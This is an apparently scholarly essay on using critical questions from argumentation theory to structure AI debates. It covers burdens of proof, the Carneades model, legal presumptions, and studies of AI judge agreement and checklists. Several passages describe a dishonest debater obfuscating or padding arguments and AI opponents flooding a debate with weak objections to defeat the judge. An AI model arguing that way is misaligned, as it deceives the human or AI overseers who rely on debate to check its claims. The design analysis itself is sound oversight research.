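Stopping at question 5 is harder to defend. Suppose we learn that Petersen comes from an old Lutheran family and fits none of the usual exceptions. The argument then succeeds without anyone checking the parish list. Yu and Zenker could reply that Swedes on Catholic parish lists are an exception. But if every piece of contrary evidence counts as an exception, question 7 is almost redundant.

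Question 6 is also awkward in a debate because a proponent could keep adding evidence and sending everyone back to question 1 until time ran out. Oddly, the argument fails if nobody knows whether there is more evidence, but can still succeed if everyone knows there is none. A debate that used this list should allow question 7 at any point and limit how many times a proponent can add evidence.

The larger problem is that completeness at this level may not help an opponent who needs something specific to say. In the bus debate, question 5 would be whether the engineer's statement is an exception to the rule that experts are usually right about their own subject. That covers bias, the wrong field, a lack of evidence and a forecast for −15 °C based on a test that never went below −6 °C. "Is anything wrong with this argument?" would cover them too. An opponent who hadn't already thought of extrapolation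 wouldn't get the idea from either question.

A complete general list is therefore more useful for deciding whether a challenge is admissible than for finding a challenge to make. Yu and Zenker left deriving specific questions for each scheme to later research. Zenker's publication list, *Dr. phil. habil. Frank Zenker*, includes a 2022 paper with Yu on arguments from authority and their critical questions.

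In *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions*, Nussbaum, Dove and Putney (2023) offer another general set of questions, designed for classrooms, which they more cautiously call "(mostly) comprehensive". They say that students can learn to ask these questions, but that teachers need something more to sustain discussion of them.

### Any challenge with a stated target

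Under the pinpoint rule, the opponent quotes a premise, or names the inference or the conclusion, and says how her point would damage it. For example, she might say, "The premise that the buses can cover 160 km at −15 °C has little support, because the engineer's test never went below −6 °C." If she says only that Eastbrook's mayor is fond of electric buses, the judge can disregard the remark, because she hasn't said which part of the argument it would damage.

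The best support for this rule is Godden and Walton's view that a critical question is legitimate because it tests whether the premises are acceptable, relevant or sufficient. On their analysis, two of the six questions about experts test whether a premise is acceptable, and the other four whether the premises are sufficient.

On this account, a question doesn't have to be on a list to be legitimate. An opponent who asks how accurate the engineer's earlier forecasts were is testing sufficiency, just as she would be if she asked about bias. Godden and Walton consider the objection that critical questions are then unnecessary, since anyone could apply the three tests directly. They answer that the questions are still useful because each scheme has its own typical failures. That is a good reason to show debaters the list, but not a reason to forbid other questions.

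The pinpoint rule can wrongly bar an opponent who can tell that something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. This is the obfuscated arguments problem again, and a dishonest proponent could cause it by making an argument long and tangled. She could also leave out her weakest premise, so that the opponent has nothing to quote. The rules should therefore let an opponent name a missing premise as the target. Walton's lists are little help, since Lumer found only one question in the whole compendium that an opponent could use to ask for a missing premise. The rules should also let an opponent name two arguments at once, which would admit the objection about relying on Eastbrook twice.

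An opponent can abuse the rule by inventing a target. She might say that the figure of 98% of journeys is unreliable because officials want to please an enthusiastic mayor. The two sides could then spend several turns arguing over whether this challenge is admissible. The judge would do better to admit any challenge that names a target and a reason, and give weak ones a low score. If the opponent has only two challenges per node, wasting one leaves her with only one more.

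### Lists as advice only

If the lists are only advice, debaters can still raise good objections that the lists omit, but they can also raise bad ones. This might be fine with a human opponent and a patient judge. An AI opponent, however, can easily write hundreds of plausible objections, which is the problem closed lists were supposed to solve.

Several philosophers think critical questions can only offer advice. Pinto described them as signposts to places where a critic might find evidence against an argument. Hernández wants to separate the questions from schemes, partly because the usual lists work badly on real arguments.

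A list of critical questions can mislead a judge even when it is only advice. Suppose she uses the three questions for position to know as a checklist. If the engineer passes all three, she may feel that she has examined the argument thoroughly and never wonder whether other engineers agree. The proponent's choice of label can therefore still influence which challenges she considers, although it no longer rules any out. Showing her the general challenges as well would reduce this risk.

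### Whether the lists have any authority

A closed list also needs a reason to treat its questions as the right ones. Blair (1998) asks for one in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*. He admires the project of Walton's 1996 book but points out that Walton lists some questions for each scheme without explaining how to decide which questions are correct or when a list is complete. Studying how people argue can't settle this, because people often argue badly.

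It is also unclear how general a scheme should be. In Blair's example, June tells a friend with a painful knee to take ibuprofen because his doctor prescribed it. Her argument could fall under a scheme about doctors and treatments, or under a broader one about authorities and problems. The list for the medical scheme would probably include a question about whether the drug is safe for this patient, but the list for the broader scheme probably wouldn't. If the lists were closed, the friend's right to raise the danger would depend on how narrowly the catalogue defined its schemes.

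Blair thinks critical questions should be about the conditions that tend to defeat a given type of inference. Finding these conditions requires knowing why the inference works. An appeal to an expert works because experts have knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Some appeals to similar cases work because it is fair to treat like cases alike. A speeding driver might say he shouldn't get a ticket because faster drivers didn't get one, and the officer might answer that there is a relevant difference, since she caught him and didn't catch them.

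Designers could write better lists of critical questions this way. If an appeal to the engineer works because she knows about winter range, they should add a question about her past forecasts.

Lumer's criticism is more radical. He judges a scheme by whether someone who has checked the premises would be justified in believing that the conclusion is true or probably true. By that standard, 79 of the 104 schemes fail. Four of these contain a false premise and eighteen need only simple additions, but the other 57 are hard to repair. They include nearly all the schemes for analogy and for deciding what to do, so two of the three arguments for the electric buses would probably fail his standard.

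He repairs the position-to-know scheme by adding three premises: the source is honest, what honest sources say about matters they know is true about 95% of the time, and no better information is available. The conclusion is then 95% probable. The third premise would be very useful in a debate, because an opponent could attack it with better information, such as a second local who says "south" or evidence that the first one misleads tourists. A proponent who had to state this premise could hardly object that such evidence was not on the list of allowed challenges. The 95% premise is more of a problem, because nobody is likely to have a reliable figure for how often engineers are right about buses in winter.

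Lumer also denies that a dialogue can make an argument good. A bad argument is no better after a gullible listener accepts all of it. Similarly, a poor opponent in an AI debate can let a bad argument stand, whichever challenges the rules allow. Lumer agrees that well-chosen critical questions help people find faults, but he objects to giving the questions any greater role.

Godden and Walton defend schemes by comparing them with fallacies. Attacking someone's character is often a fallacy, but it can be reasonable, for instance when a witness has a record of lying. Similarly, an argument can fit a good scheme and still be bad. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects every argument that fits a scheme to be good, but it doesn't explain how much support is sufficient, which Lumer demands.

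How strong the support for a claim must be may depend on the setting. In Pinto's example, which Hansen discusses, a customer in a shop might accept a visible sign that a ring is gold, while a court hearing an insurance claim would want an expert. Hansen considers the reply that different kinds of dialogue have different standards, but doesn't think this is a sufficient answer, because some arguments from sign are stronger than some arguments from experts. The designer of a debate has to tell the judge what strength of support to require.

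In *A Simple Theory of Argument Schemes*, Goddu (2021) doubts that schemes are useful as a fundamental part of a complete theory of arguments. On his minimalist view, a scheme is just a set of sentences and sentence patterns with blanks, such as "x is an expert in y". He accepts that such schemes don't do two of the main things theorists want from them, which are to help people find hidden premises and to keep the number of argument types manageable. He thinks theorists should give up those two aims and pay more attention to the individual sentence patterns.

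This criticism is theoretical, so a short catalogue could still work in practice. But it also suggests a better way to organise the questions. A designer could attach the question about what an expert knows to the pattern "x is an expert in y" instead of to the scheme for expert opinion. The opponent would then get that prompt whenever a proponent relied on someone's expertise, even if the argument was labelled as cause to effect.

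## Deciding who must answer and when an argument falls

When an opponent asks a critical question, the argument could lapse until the proponent answers, or it could stand until the opponent brings evidence against it. Either rule gives bad results if a debate applies it to every question. Sorting the questions in advance works better. The proponent should have to show that the argument has what any decent argument of its type needs, such as evidence behind an expert's opinion, while the opponent should have to prove less common faults, such as bias.

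### Two theories about asking

Walton wrote in 1996 that asking an appropriate critical question shifts the burden of proof back to the proponent. *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* (Walton and Godden, 2005) calls this the prevailing view of the time. Doubts grew when researchers tried to draw critical questions in argument diagrams and noticed that some questions seemed to carry their own burden of proof.

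*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) names two positions on what happens when an opponent asks a critical question. Under the shifting burden theory, asking the question is enough to make the argument fail unless the proponent gives an appropriate answer. Under the backup evidence theory, the proponent does not owe a reply until the opponent supports the question with some evidence. Pinto's view was close to the backup evidence theory, since he put the burden of finding damaging evidence on the opponent.

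Suppose the opponent in the bus debate asks whether the engineer is biased, without any reason to think so. Under the shifting burden theory, the proponent has to show that she isn't. The proponent can point out that the engineer has no ties to a bus manufacturer, but the opponent can then ask about friends and old grudges, and nobody can rule out every source of bias. An opponent could stall any appeal to an expert this way without giving evidence of bias. A limit of two challenges per node wouldn't prevent this, because one unanswerable question is enough to defeat the argument.

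Suppose the opponent asks what evidence the engineer had, and only the council has the engineer's notes. Under the backup evidence theory, the opponent first has to show that the evidence is missing or poor. The opponent can't do that without the notes, so the argument stands even if the engineer was guessing.

### Verheij's four roles

Verheij (2003), in *Dialectical argumentation with argumentation schemes*, made a start on sorting the questions. Verheij, who works on AI and law at the University of Groningen, found that critical questions play four roles:

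- They ask whether a premise is true. Is the engineer an expert on batteries in cold weather?
- They point to an exception. Did she make a mistake?
- They set a condition for using the scheme at all.
- They point to other arguments about the conclusion. Do other engineers say the buses will fail?

His legal example shows how a condition differs from an exception. Someone who has committed a crime can get up to the maximum sentence for it. One condition is that he has come before a qualified criminal judge, and one exception is that he acted under force majeure. The prosecutor's argument needs the condition, but the prosecutor doesn't have to mention force majeure unless there is some sign of it.

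Like Wyner, Verheij thinks there is no need to list critical questions about premises, because using a scheme presupposes that its premises are true or well supported. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, agree that the expertise, field and opinion questions for arguments from expert opinion are arguably redundant for this reason.

Gordon and colleagues reply that this makes sense only if the information is fixed and the task is to work out what follows from it. In a dialogue, someone also has to decide what silence means. In their example from Dutch civil law, a plaintiff claims to have a contract with the defendant because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. The reasoning is fine, but the plaintiff still has to bring evidence of the offer and the acceptance, such as witnesses. If he does and the defendant says nothing,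 the court has to accept the plaintiff's factual claims, which a denial would have left open.

So whether or not a debate lists these questions, its record needs to show which premises the opponent has challenged.

### How Carneades works

Gordon and colleagues designed a model, and a program to run it, that uses this record to work out which arguments stand. They named it Carneades after a Greek sceptic who emphasised plausible reasoning. Whoever writes a scheme for Carneades sorts its premises into three types:

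- An ordinary premise needs support from the start.
- An assumption counts as true until someone questions it, and then it needs support.
- An exception counts as absent until someone supports it. If it applies, it cancels the argument.

Each statement also has a status. It is "stated" when it first appears in an argument and "questioned" once a debater challenges it. Later, someone with the authority to decide, such as a judge, can mark it "accepted" or "rejected".

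Finally, each statement has a proof standard, which fixes how much support it needs. The 2007 model has three, and all of them count only defensible arguments, meaning arguments whose premises all hold:

- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- Best argument: some defensible argument for the statement outranks every defensible argument against it.
- Dialectical validity: there is at least one defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

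Suppose one engineer says the buses will cope, another says they won't, and both arguments are defensible. Both statements pass under the scintilla of evidence standard, and neither passes under dialectical validity. Under best argument, the result depends on how the judge ranks the two engineers, and neither statement passes if she ranks them equally.

The test for whether a premise holds combines its type with the statement's status:

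| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | Holds if it meets its standard | Holds | Cancels the argument if it meets its standard |
| Questioned | Holds if it meets its standard | Holds if it meets its standard | Cancels the argument if it meets its standard |
| Accepted | Holds | Holds | Cancels the argument |
| Rejected | Fails | Fails | Has no effect |

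The program starts with the statements that have no arguments beneath them and works upwards. Because the rules forbid circular arguments, it always gives each statement exactly one verdict.

Merely asking a critical question makes a difference only when the question challenges an assumption, and the shifting burden theory applies to these questions. An exception has no effect until someone gives evidence for it, as in the backup evidence theory. Questioning an ordinary premise changes nothing because the proponent already had to support it, so Verheij was right that such questions are redundant.

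### The engineer's testimony, move by move

Gordon and colleagues sort the six expert-opinion questions as follows:

| Question, applied to the buses | Premise type | Who must bring evidence | If the opponent only asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field: is she an expert on batteries in the cold? | Ordinary premise | Proponent, from the start | No change |
| Opinion: did she say the buses will cope? | Ordinary premise | Proponent, from the start | No change |
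| Expertise: is she a credible expert? | Assumption | Proponent, once asked | The argument falls until she supports it |
| Backup evidence: did she have evidence? | Assumption | Proponent, once asked | The argument falls until she supports it |
| Trustworthiness: is she unreliable? | Exception | Opponent | The argument stands |
| Consistency: do other experts disagree? | Exception | Opponent | The argument stands |

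A short exchange shows the argument falling and recovering. It uses the lowest standard, scintilla of evidence, for every statement.

| Move | The argument afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The proponent says that an expert engineer expects the buses to cope, but gives no evidence. | Fails, because two ordinary premises have no support |
| 2. She produces the engineer's CV and report, and the judge accepts both premises. | Stands |
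| 3. The opponent asks what evidence the engineer had. | Fails, because a questioned assumption has no support |
| 4. The proponent produces the results of last winter's test of two buses. | Stands |
| 5. The opponent asks whether the engineer is biased. | Stands |
| 6. The opponent quotes a second engineer who says the buses will fail. | Fails, because an exception applies |
| 7. The proponent shows that he was writing about unheated batteries, and the judge rejects the claim that he meant these buses. | Stands |

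At move 2, the opponent could demand proof that the CV is genuine, then proof of that proof, and so on. In Carneades, these demands end when the judge accepts a statement, because an accepted statement needs no further support. In an AI debate, the judge could accept a quotation as soon as she has found it in the source.

The proponent doesn't have to write out all six premises at move 1. Gordon and Walton's *The Carneades Argumentation Framework* describes an earlier version in which debaters can reveal the premises behind critical questions during the dialogue. This keeps the arguments short, but the catalogue still has to fix each premise's type beforehand, or the two sides will argue about that too.

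### Why bias and disagreement are for the opponent to prove

According to Walton and Gordon, anyone who cites an expert takes for granted that the expert is credible, works in the right field, said what is attributed to her and had some evidence for it, because the argument makes little sense otherwise. But nobody assumes that an expert is untrustworthy or that her colleagues contradict her, so a critic who suggests either of these has to say what the expert did wrong or what her colleagues said.

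This is a weak reason for treating the questions differently. A proponent who relies on the engineer surely assumes both that the engineer is honest and that she had evidence. Gordon and colleagues give the better reason that it's much easier to find one case of unreliable behaviour than to prove there has never been one. It's also much easier to find one engineer who disagrees than to prove that none does. Their general principle is to give the burden to the side with better access to the evidence.

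They call this choice a policy issue that depends on the subject, and it could easily be different in an AI debate. Two debaters with the same search tools can look equally well for engineers who disagree, so it is fair to make the opponent do it. But suppose the proponent relies on a consultant whose contract only the proponent has seen. The opponent can't find out whether the consultant gets a bonus if the town buys the buses, so the proponent should have to produce the contract.

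Broadfoot's *Presumptions Under Arizona Law* describes a similar legal rule. If a parcel passes through several carriers and arrives damaged, the law presumes that the last carrier damaged it, because the carriers, unlike the customer, had a chance to watch the parcel.

### When an answer is good enough

In Carneades, an answer restores a questioned assumption if it meets the proof standard. Godden and Walton think a perfunctory answer can be enough, and that the questioner then has to show what is wrong with it.

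Their main example is the question about alternatives to a plan. The proponent can reply that she has listed every option she can think of and ask whether the opponent knows of others. This reply is fair because nobody can list every possible alternative. It is enough if the opponent asked only to probe the argument. But if he meant the question as an objection, he implied that a better option exists and should name it.

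The same approach works badly for the question about evidence. A proponent could reply "yes, she had evidence" every time, and the opponent would then have to show that the evidence was missing, just as under the backup evidence theory but one turn later. To prevent this, the rules should require the answer to include a fact the opponent can check, such as the dates and temperatures of the engineer's test.

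Godden and Walton's approach does help end the questioning. Once the proponent has given a proper answer, the opponent can't reopen the matter just by asking again. She has to bring something new, such as the temperature log showing that the test never went below −6 °C.

### How much evidence defeats a presumption

At move 6, a single engineer was enough to defeat the argument. An opponent could nearly always find one, or at least an anonymous post by someone claiming to be one. Lawyers have argued for a century about a similar problem with legal presumptions, which are facts that a court treats as established once a party has proved certain other facts.

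Walton and Gordon discuss a man who fell on a dark staircase and sued the building's owner, who said she had posted him a letter warning that the lights were out. The law presumes that a properly addressed, stamped and posted letter arrived. The man said he checked his post every day and never received the letter.

Under the "bursting bubble" theory of James Thayer and John Wigmore, an addressee's testimony that a mailed letter never came is enough to end the presumption that it arrived, and the jury decides from the evidence whether it did. Under the theory of Edmund Morgan and Charles McCormick, the addressee has to show that the letter more likely than not never came.

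Morgan complained that under Thayer's theory even evidence that nobody believes can end a presumption. Broadfoot describes a Rhode Island case in which an employee damaged the plaintiff's property while driving his employer's car. The law presumed that the employee was driving it for work. Only the employer testified otherwise, and neither the judge nor the jury believed him. Yet the employer argued that his testimony had ended the presumption, so the plaintiff, who had no other evidence on the point, should lose.

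AI opponents can produce weak evidence with very little effort, so the bursting bubble theory would let them abuse exceptions almost as easily as bare questions. Morgan's rule prevents this, but it disadvantages an honest opponent who has found one worrying fact and can't investigate further.

*Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, in the Idaho Rules of Evidence, offers a reasonable middle course. The party attacking the presumption must produce enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact is false. If it doesn't, the court treats the fact as proved. But the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the court in the end, stays with the party that had it originally. In the bus debate, an anonymous post wouldn't be enough to raise the exception, but a signed report by an engineer who had tested the same model would.

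Walton and Gordon criticise Verheij's system on similar grounds. They say that in his system the slightest argument for an exception can be enough, while a condition needs support even if nobody disputes it. Debate designers can avoid both problems by setting a standard of proof for each statement, as Carneades allows.

### What happens in a tie

The party that has to raise an issue may not be the one that has to win it. In a murder example from Gordon and colleagues, the defence calls a witness who says the victim attacked the accused with a knife. That is enough to raise self-defence. The prosecution then calls a witness who says the accused had time to run away.

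Suppose two witnesses disagree about whether a killing was self-defence, and they are equally convincing. The claim of self-defence survives in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to disprove it, but fails in a civil case about the same killing, where the defendant has to prove it. A debate also needs a rule for ties, because without one, two judges who agree about all the evidence could still give opposite verdicts.

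Ties can also occur lower in the tree. Suppose the second engineer's report counts against the buses only if he tested the same model, and the evidence about that is evenly balanced. Under the best argument standard, the claim that he tested the same model fails, so his report no longer counts against the buses at all. Some logicians object that such an argument isn't fully defeated and should still cast doubt on others. Gordon and colleagues answer that whoever relied on the claim had the burden of proving it and failed to do so. Their approach is much simpler for a judge, who would otherwise have to keep track of partly defeated arguments.

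### Critical questions as attacks

Other systems represent critical questions as attacks between arguments. In DefLog, Verheij's logic, a witness's testimony that a suspect is guilty can look like this, where × means that the statement after it is defeated:

testimony → guilty

unreliable → ×(testimony → guilty)

The second line is an undercutter.

ASPIC+, the framework that Modgil and Prakken describe, has all three kinds of attack. If a designer writes Carneades's two assumptions into the argument as premises, challenges to the engineer's field, statement, expertise or evidence are premise attacks. Evidence of bias is an undercutter, and the second engineer's report is both an undercutter and a rebuttal.

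Wyner pointed out that a bare question can't attack an argument, so ASPIC+ on its own follows the backup evidence theory throughout. A designer who wants questions to suspend assumptions has to add a rule, such as one that removes a questioned assumption from the available premises until the proponent supports it.

Prakken and Sartor's *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* uses a simplified version of ASPIC+. In this version, a rebuttal fails if its target is stronger, but an undercutter succeeds however weak it is, unless another argument defeats it. So if the opponent has even weak evidence that the engineer is biased, the proponent has to attack that evidence and can't just say that the engineer's testimony is stronger.

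Prakken and Sartor then add the burden of persuasion. The side with the burden wins a clash only if its argument outweighs the other side's by more than a margin, β. For the criminal standard, their illustrative value is β = 0.8, with weights on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prosecution's argument against self-defence has a weight of 0.95 and the argument for it has 0.05, the prosecution wins, because 0.95 is more than 0.05 + 0.8. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the question stays undecided. For the ordinary civil standard, β is zero, so any lead is enough.

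The burden can also be reversed. In Italian law, they explain, a doctor sued for malpractice has to prove that he wasn't negligent. If the evidence is balanced, the court treats him as negligent instead of leaving the matter open.

They also find a problem in Carneades. Once the accused has raised self-defence, the user has to replace the exception "self-defence" with an ordinary premise, "no self-defence". Otherwise the murder charge would stand even if there were still reasonable doubt about self-defence. But the prosecution then needs an argument that there was no self-defence, so it can't succeed just by discrediting the defence's witness. The same change in the bus debate would be unfair to a proponent who had shown that the only evidence of bias was a forgery, because she would still have to prove that the engineer was unbiased.

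### A rule for debates

A designer could combine these ideas in the following rule:

1. The proponent gives evidence for each premise in the scheme when she makes the argument. Without it, the argument doesn't count.
2. The catalogue marks every other question as an assumption or an exception. It is an exception if the proponent would have to prove that something doesn't exist.
3. If the opponent questions an assumption, the argument lapses until the proponent answers with a specific fact that the judge can check.
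4. To raise an exception, the opponent has to bring evidence that could persuade a reasonable judge. If only the proponent has access to the evidence, the opponent can instead require her to produce it.
5. After a proper answer, the opponent needs new evidence to reopen the point.
6. If the evidence for an exception collapses, the argument stands again. If the judge still can't decide at the end whether the exception applies, the argument falls.
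7. When an argument falls, its conclusion loses that support. The judge doesn't treat the conclusion as false.

The sixth point, that the proponent loses ties, is the most debatable, because an opponent could try to create enough confusion to force a tie. But if the argument survived a tie, the proponent would have the same incentive. It seems fairer for the proponent to lose ties, since she chose to make the argument and the opponent has already had to bring respectable evidence.

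The rule must also cover questions the opponent doesn't raise. In law, a party who doesn't contest a claim implicitly concedes it. Gordon and Walton call the duty to contest the burden of questioning in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*. An unquestioned assumption should likewise count as true for the rest of the debate. But the judge shouldn't take silence as evidence that it is true, because an opponent with two challenges per node has to leave most questions unasked.

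The other two arguments for the buses fit the same rule. For the analogy, the proponent has to show from the start that Eastbrook's service ran normally and that the two towns are similar. The opponent has to name a relevant difference or a competing case such as Highmoor, since the proponent can't prove that none exists. For running costs, the proponent has to support the predicted saving, and the opponent has to name any bad effects. If only the council has the figures for the loan repayments, these might be an exception, and the opponent could require the proponent to produce the figures.

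The fifth point applies to the engineer's evidence. Once the proponent has cited last winter's test, the opponent can reopen the matter with the temperature log, and the proponent has to answer or lose the argument. She could point out that Eastbrook's buses also have heated batteries and ran normally on nights of −14 °C. That is a good answer, but all three of her arguments would then depend on Eastbrook.

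## Scoring the answers so that judges agree

In the most relevant study so far, two AI judges agreed fairly well about which answers to critical questions failed. The study doesn't show that the schemes caused this agreement, because nobody scored the same arguments without them. The closest substitute is research on yes-or-no checklists, which suggests that checklists often make AI judges agree more with each other but improve their accuracy much less. A score sheet should therefore contain narrow questions, but the judge should estimate how much support each argument gives its conclusion rather than simply add up the answers.

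### Nine models defend their moral verdicts

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, by Daan Henselmans, Derck Prinzhorn and Arno Libert of the Aithos Research Foundation in Amsterdam, scored how well nine language models defended their decisions on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. In an invented example, a nurse discovers that a colleague has been giving leftover medicine to a patient who can't afford it. The model says she shouldn't report him because the patient's health matters more than the rule.

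The study had four phases:

1. The model gives its verdict. The researchers keep two texts, the reasoning before the verdict and the justification that the model then offers the reader.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picks the scheme that best fits each text and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers separately.

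The judge in phase 2 chose from thirteen schemes that the researchers thought relevant to moral questions, such as argument from values, from consequences, from an established rule and from someone's need for help. In the nurse's case, the judge might choose value-based practical reasoning and ask whether she could protect the patient without hiding what her colleague did.

The judges scored each answer on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: acceptability (whether the claims are reasonable to believe), relevance (whether they bear on the conclusion) and grounds (whether together they give enough reason for it). Each score was 1 (not met), 2 (partly met) or 3 (fully met). The judges then scored the defence as a whole in the same way, with "sufficiency" in place of grounds. A defence failed if any of these scores was 1.

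| Model | Defences that failed | Judges disagreed about failure | Same scheme for reasoning and justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.5% | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 1.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 2.8% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 3.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 4.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 4.5% | 66.5% |
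| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 30.3% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 29.0% | 62.5% |

Hardly any defences failed on relevance or acceptability. Nearly all the failures were on grounds and overall sufficiency, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on overall sufficiency in 51.1% of its defences, and Llama 3.3 failed on grounds in 46.9%.

Defences with low scores for grounds were about as long as those with high scores, but they hedged more. Words such as "might" and "could" made up 1.34% of their text, compared with 0.88% in the other defences. Only about 2% of all defences contradicted themselves outright. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring detects when a model narrows its claim, but not whether it was right to do so.

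This would be a serious flaw in a debate. When the opponent points out that the town's depot can charge only twelve buses, an honest proponent should scale back her proposal from replacing forty buses to twelve. A judge using these criteria might give her a lower score for sufficiency than a proponent who insisted on all forty.

The last column of the table shows how often a model's reasoning and justification had the same scheme, which ranged from 58% to 80% of dilemmas depending on the model. The researchers think models recast their arguments for readers, because argument from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications. Some of the mismatches may be labelling errors, since a single judge chose all the labels and the study doesn't report how consistently that judge labels the same text. Two labels would also match about half the time by chance, because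 about 70% of all the texts were labelled value-based practical reasoning.

The two versions of an argument can therefore call for different critical questions. Debate rules should apply the label to the argument as the debater presents it to the judge, because the opponent has to answer that version.

### What 89.6% agreement means

The two judges agreed about failure on 89.6% of the 3,389 defences that both had scored, and a person reviewed the other 352. That sounds high, but most defences passed, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. On average they failed 18.2% of the defences. If both failed about that share, kappa works out as follows:

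pₑ = 0.182² + 0.818² = 0.702

κ = (0.896 − 0.702) / (1 − 0.702) = 0.65

In 1,000 defences, both judges would fail 130, exactly one would fail 104, and both would pass the other 766. When one judge failed a defence, the other also failed it only about 71% of the time. The true kappa for the overall verdict may be slightly higher, because the disagreements counted in the paper's appendix seem to include every defence where the judges differed on any score, even if both failed it.

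Agreement was also much worse for the two models that failed more often, where it mattered most. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.8 for the seven models that rarely failed, but only about 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. These figures are rough, partly because the disagreement rates for individual models add up to about 300 cases instead of 352. Each of the two models also had a particular problem that could explain the low agreement. Llama often ignored the required answer format, so the judges were partly scoring jumbled text, and Claude was judging its own work. But GPT-5.4 failed Claude on overall sufficiency about as often as Claude failed itself, so Claude doesn't seem to have favoured itself.

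None of this shows that schemes help judges agree. One judge chose every scheme and wrote every question, so the two scoring judges could not disagree about either. If each had chosen its own scheme, they would sometimes have asked different questions and scored different answers. Since nobody scored the defences without critical questions, the agreement might have come entirely from Govier's three criteria, which are the same for every scheme.

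### Do checklists make judges agree?

No study has compared judges who use a scheme's critical questions with those who judge freely, but several have compared yes-or-no checklists with looser instructions. A checklist resembles a list of critical questions, although it usually covers the quality of a text rather than the weak points of one argument.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced ratings from 1 to 5 with lists of yes-or-no questions. Instead of rating a summary's fluency, the judge answers questions such as whether every word is spelled correctly and whether every sentence is complete. The score is the share of yes answers. Across twelve AI judges, this raised the average agreement between them by 0.45, a large gain.

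*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle unsolved biomedical questions, also reports a large gain in agreement between judges. The correlation between their scores was 0.35 when they scored answers freely on a few broad qualities, and 0.82 when they all used a checklist written in advance for each question. A fixed list helps because every judge checks the same things. A typed debate would have the same advantage if both judges received the same critical questions.

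Checklists don't always help, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured agreement among five AI judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two raters. Splitting the instructions into a list of smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement, from 0.577 to 0.556 for news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 for medical conversations. Agreement on the summaries rose to about 0.65 when a model rewrote the criteria that had caused the most disagreement, while rewriting other criteria had little effect. Rewriting the most disputed criteria made no clear difference for medical conversations or chat replies.

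A designer could use this method on critical questions. In the bus debate, judges might disagree about "Is the engineer a credible expert?" because some count her thirty years with diesel engines as relevant expertise and others don't. The designer could replace it with "Has she worked with batteries in cold weather?" and leave the other questions unchanged.

It may also help to ask AI judges one question at a time. *RubricEval* (2026) reports that they were more accurate and varied less when they considered each criterion separately and explained their reasoning. However, this requires a separate request to the model for each criterion. Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in a pilot test, so it would make sense to try asking several questions together first.

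### Do checklists make judges more accurate?

The gains in accuracy are much smaller. In Lee and colleagues' study, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.48 to 0.56 for conversations. Results varied widely between judges. GPT-4o improved from 0.32 to 0.50 on summaries, while Mistral Small fell from 0.58 to 0.47 on conversations. The 0.08 gain in correlation with people and the 0.45 gain in agreement between judges are on different scales, so they aren't directly comparable, but agreement clearly improved more reliably.

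Han and Kim found that the five judges agreed more about the summaries after the rewriting, but their match with expert ratings was effectively unchanged (−0.007). *OpenBioRQ* left agreement with human experts for later work, so its judges may also have come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

*CQA-Eval* (2025) studied long answers to clinical questions. Detailed instructions didn't consistently make the AI judge agree more with medical experts, and detailed yes-or-no ratings made it agree less. Detailed instructions could still help when the judge rated factual correctness on a three-point scale. This is a good reason to let judges mark an answer "partly right" on a score sheet.

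In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) invented twelve company computer systems with known security problems and had AI judges check reports about them. A report passed only if it satisfied every item on a checklist. About 96% of correct reports passed when a researcher had written the checklist by hand, but about 4% passed when a model had written it, because the model had added demands that weren't part of the task, such as recommending a fix for each problem.

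Three judge models agreed closely with each other whichever list they used, but with the model's list they rejected nearly every good report. When the researchers instead asked for a score from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a pass, the three judges passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports.

A bad critical question could make every judge wrong in the same way. Suppose the catalogue required every expert to be backed by a second expert. Judges would very consistently reject the engineer's testimony whenever she was the only person who had tested the buses, and their agreement would look like evidence that the rule worked.

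How the judge combines the answers also matters. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good arguments on each of the six questions about experts, and these mistakes are independent, requiring a pass on all six will reject 26% of good arguments. Using a similar list of checks written by a model, Asgari and colleagues found that allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. But that rule would be dangerous in a debate, where a single failure, such as a forged report, can defeat an argument.

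*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) uses a trained model to combine the yes-or-no answers instead of weighting every question equally. It reports better agreement and more consistent scores from the same judge. The method could work for a debate with plenty of scored examples, but a new catalogue won't have any.

Letting a model tidy up the questions by itself is also risky. When Asgari and colleagues had a model do this to the hand-written checks, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another test, a model deleted a useful check as too vague. The revised lists caught only 8% to 25% of reports that omitted an unexpected problem, while the original had caught all of them.

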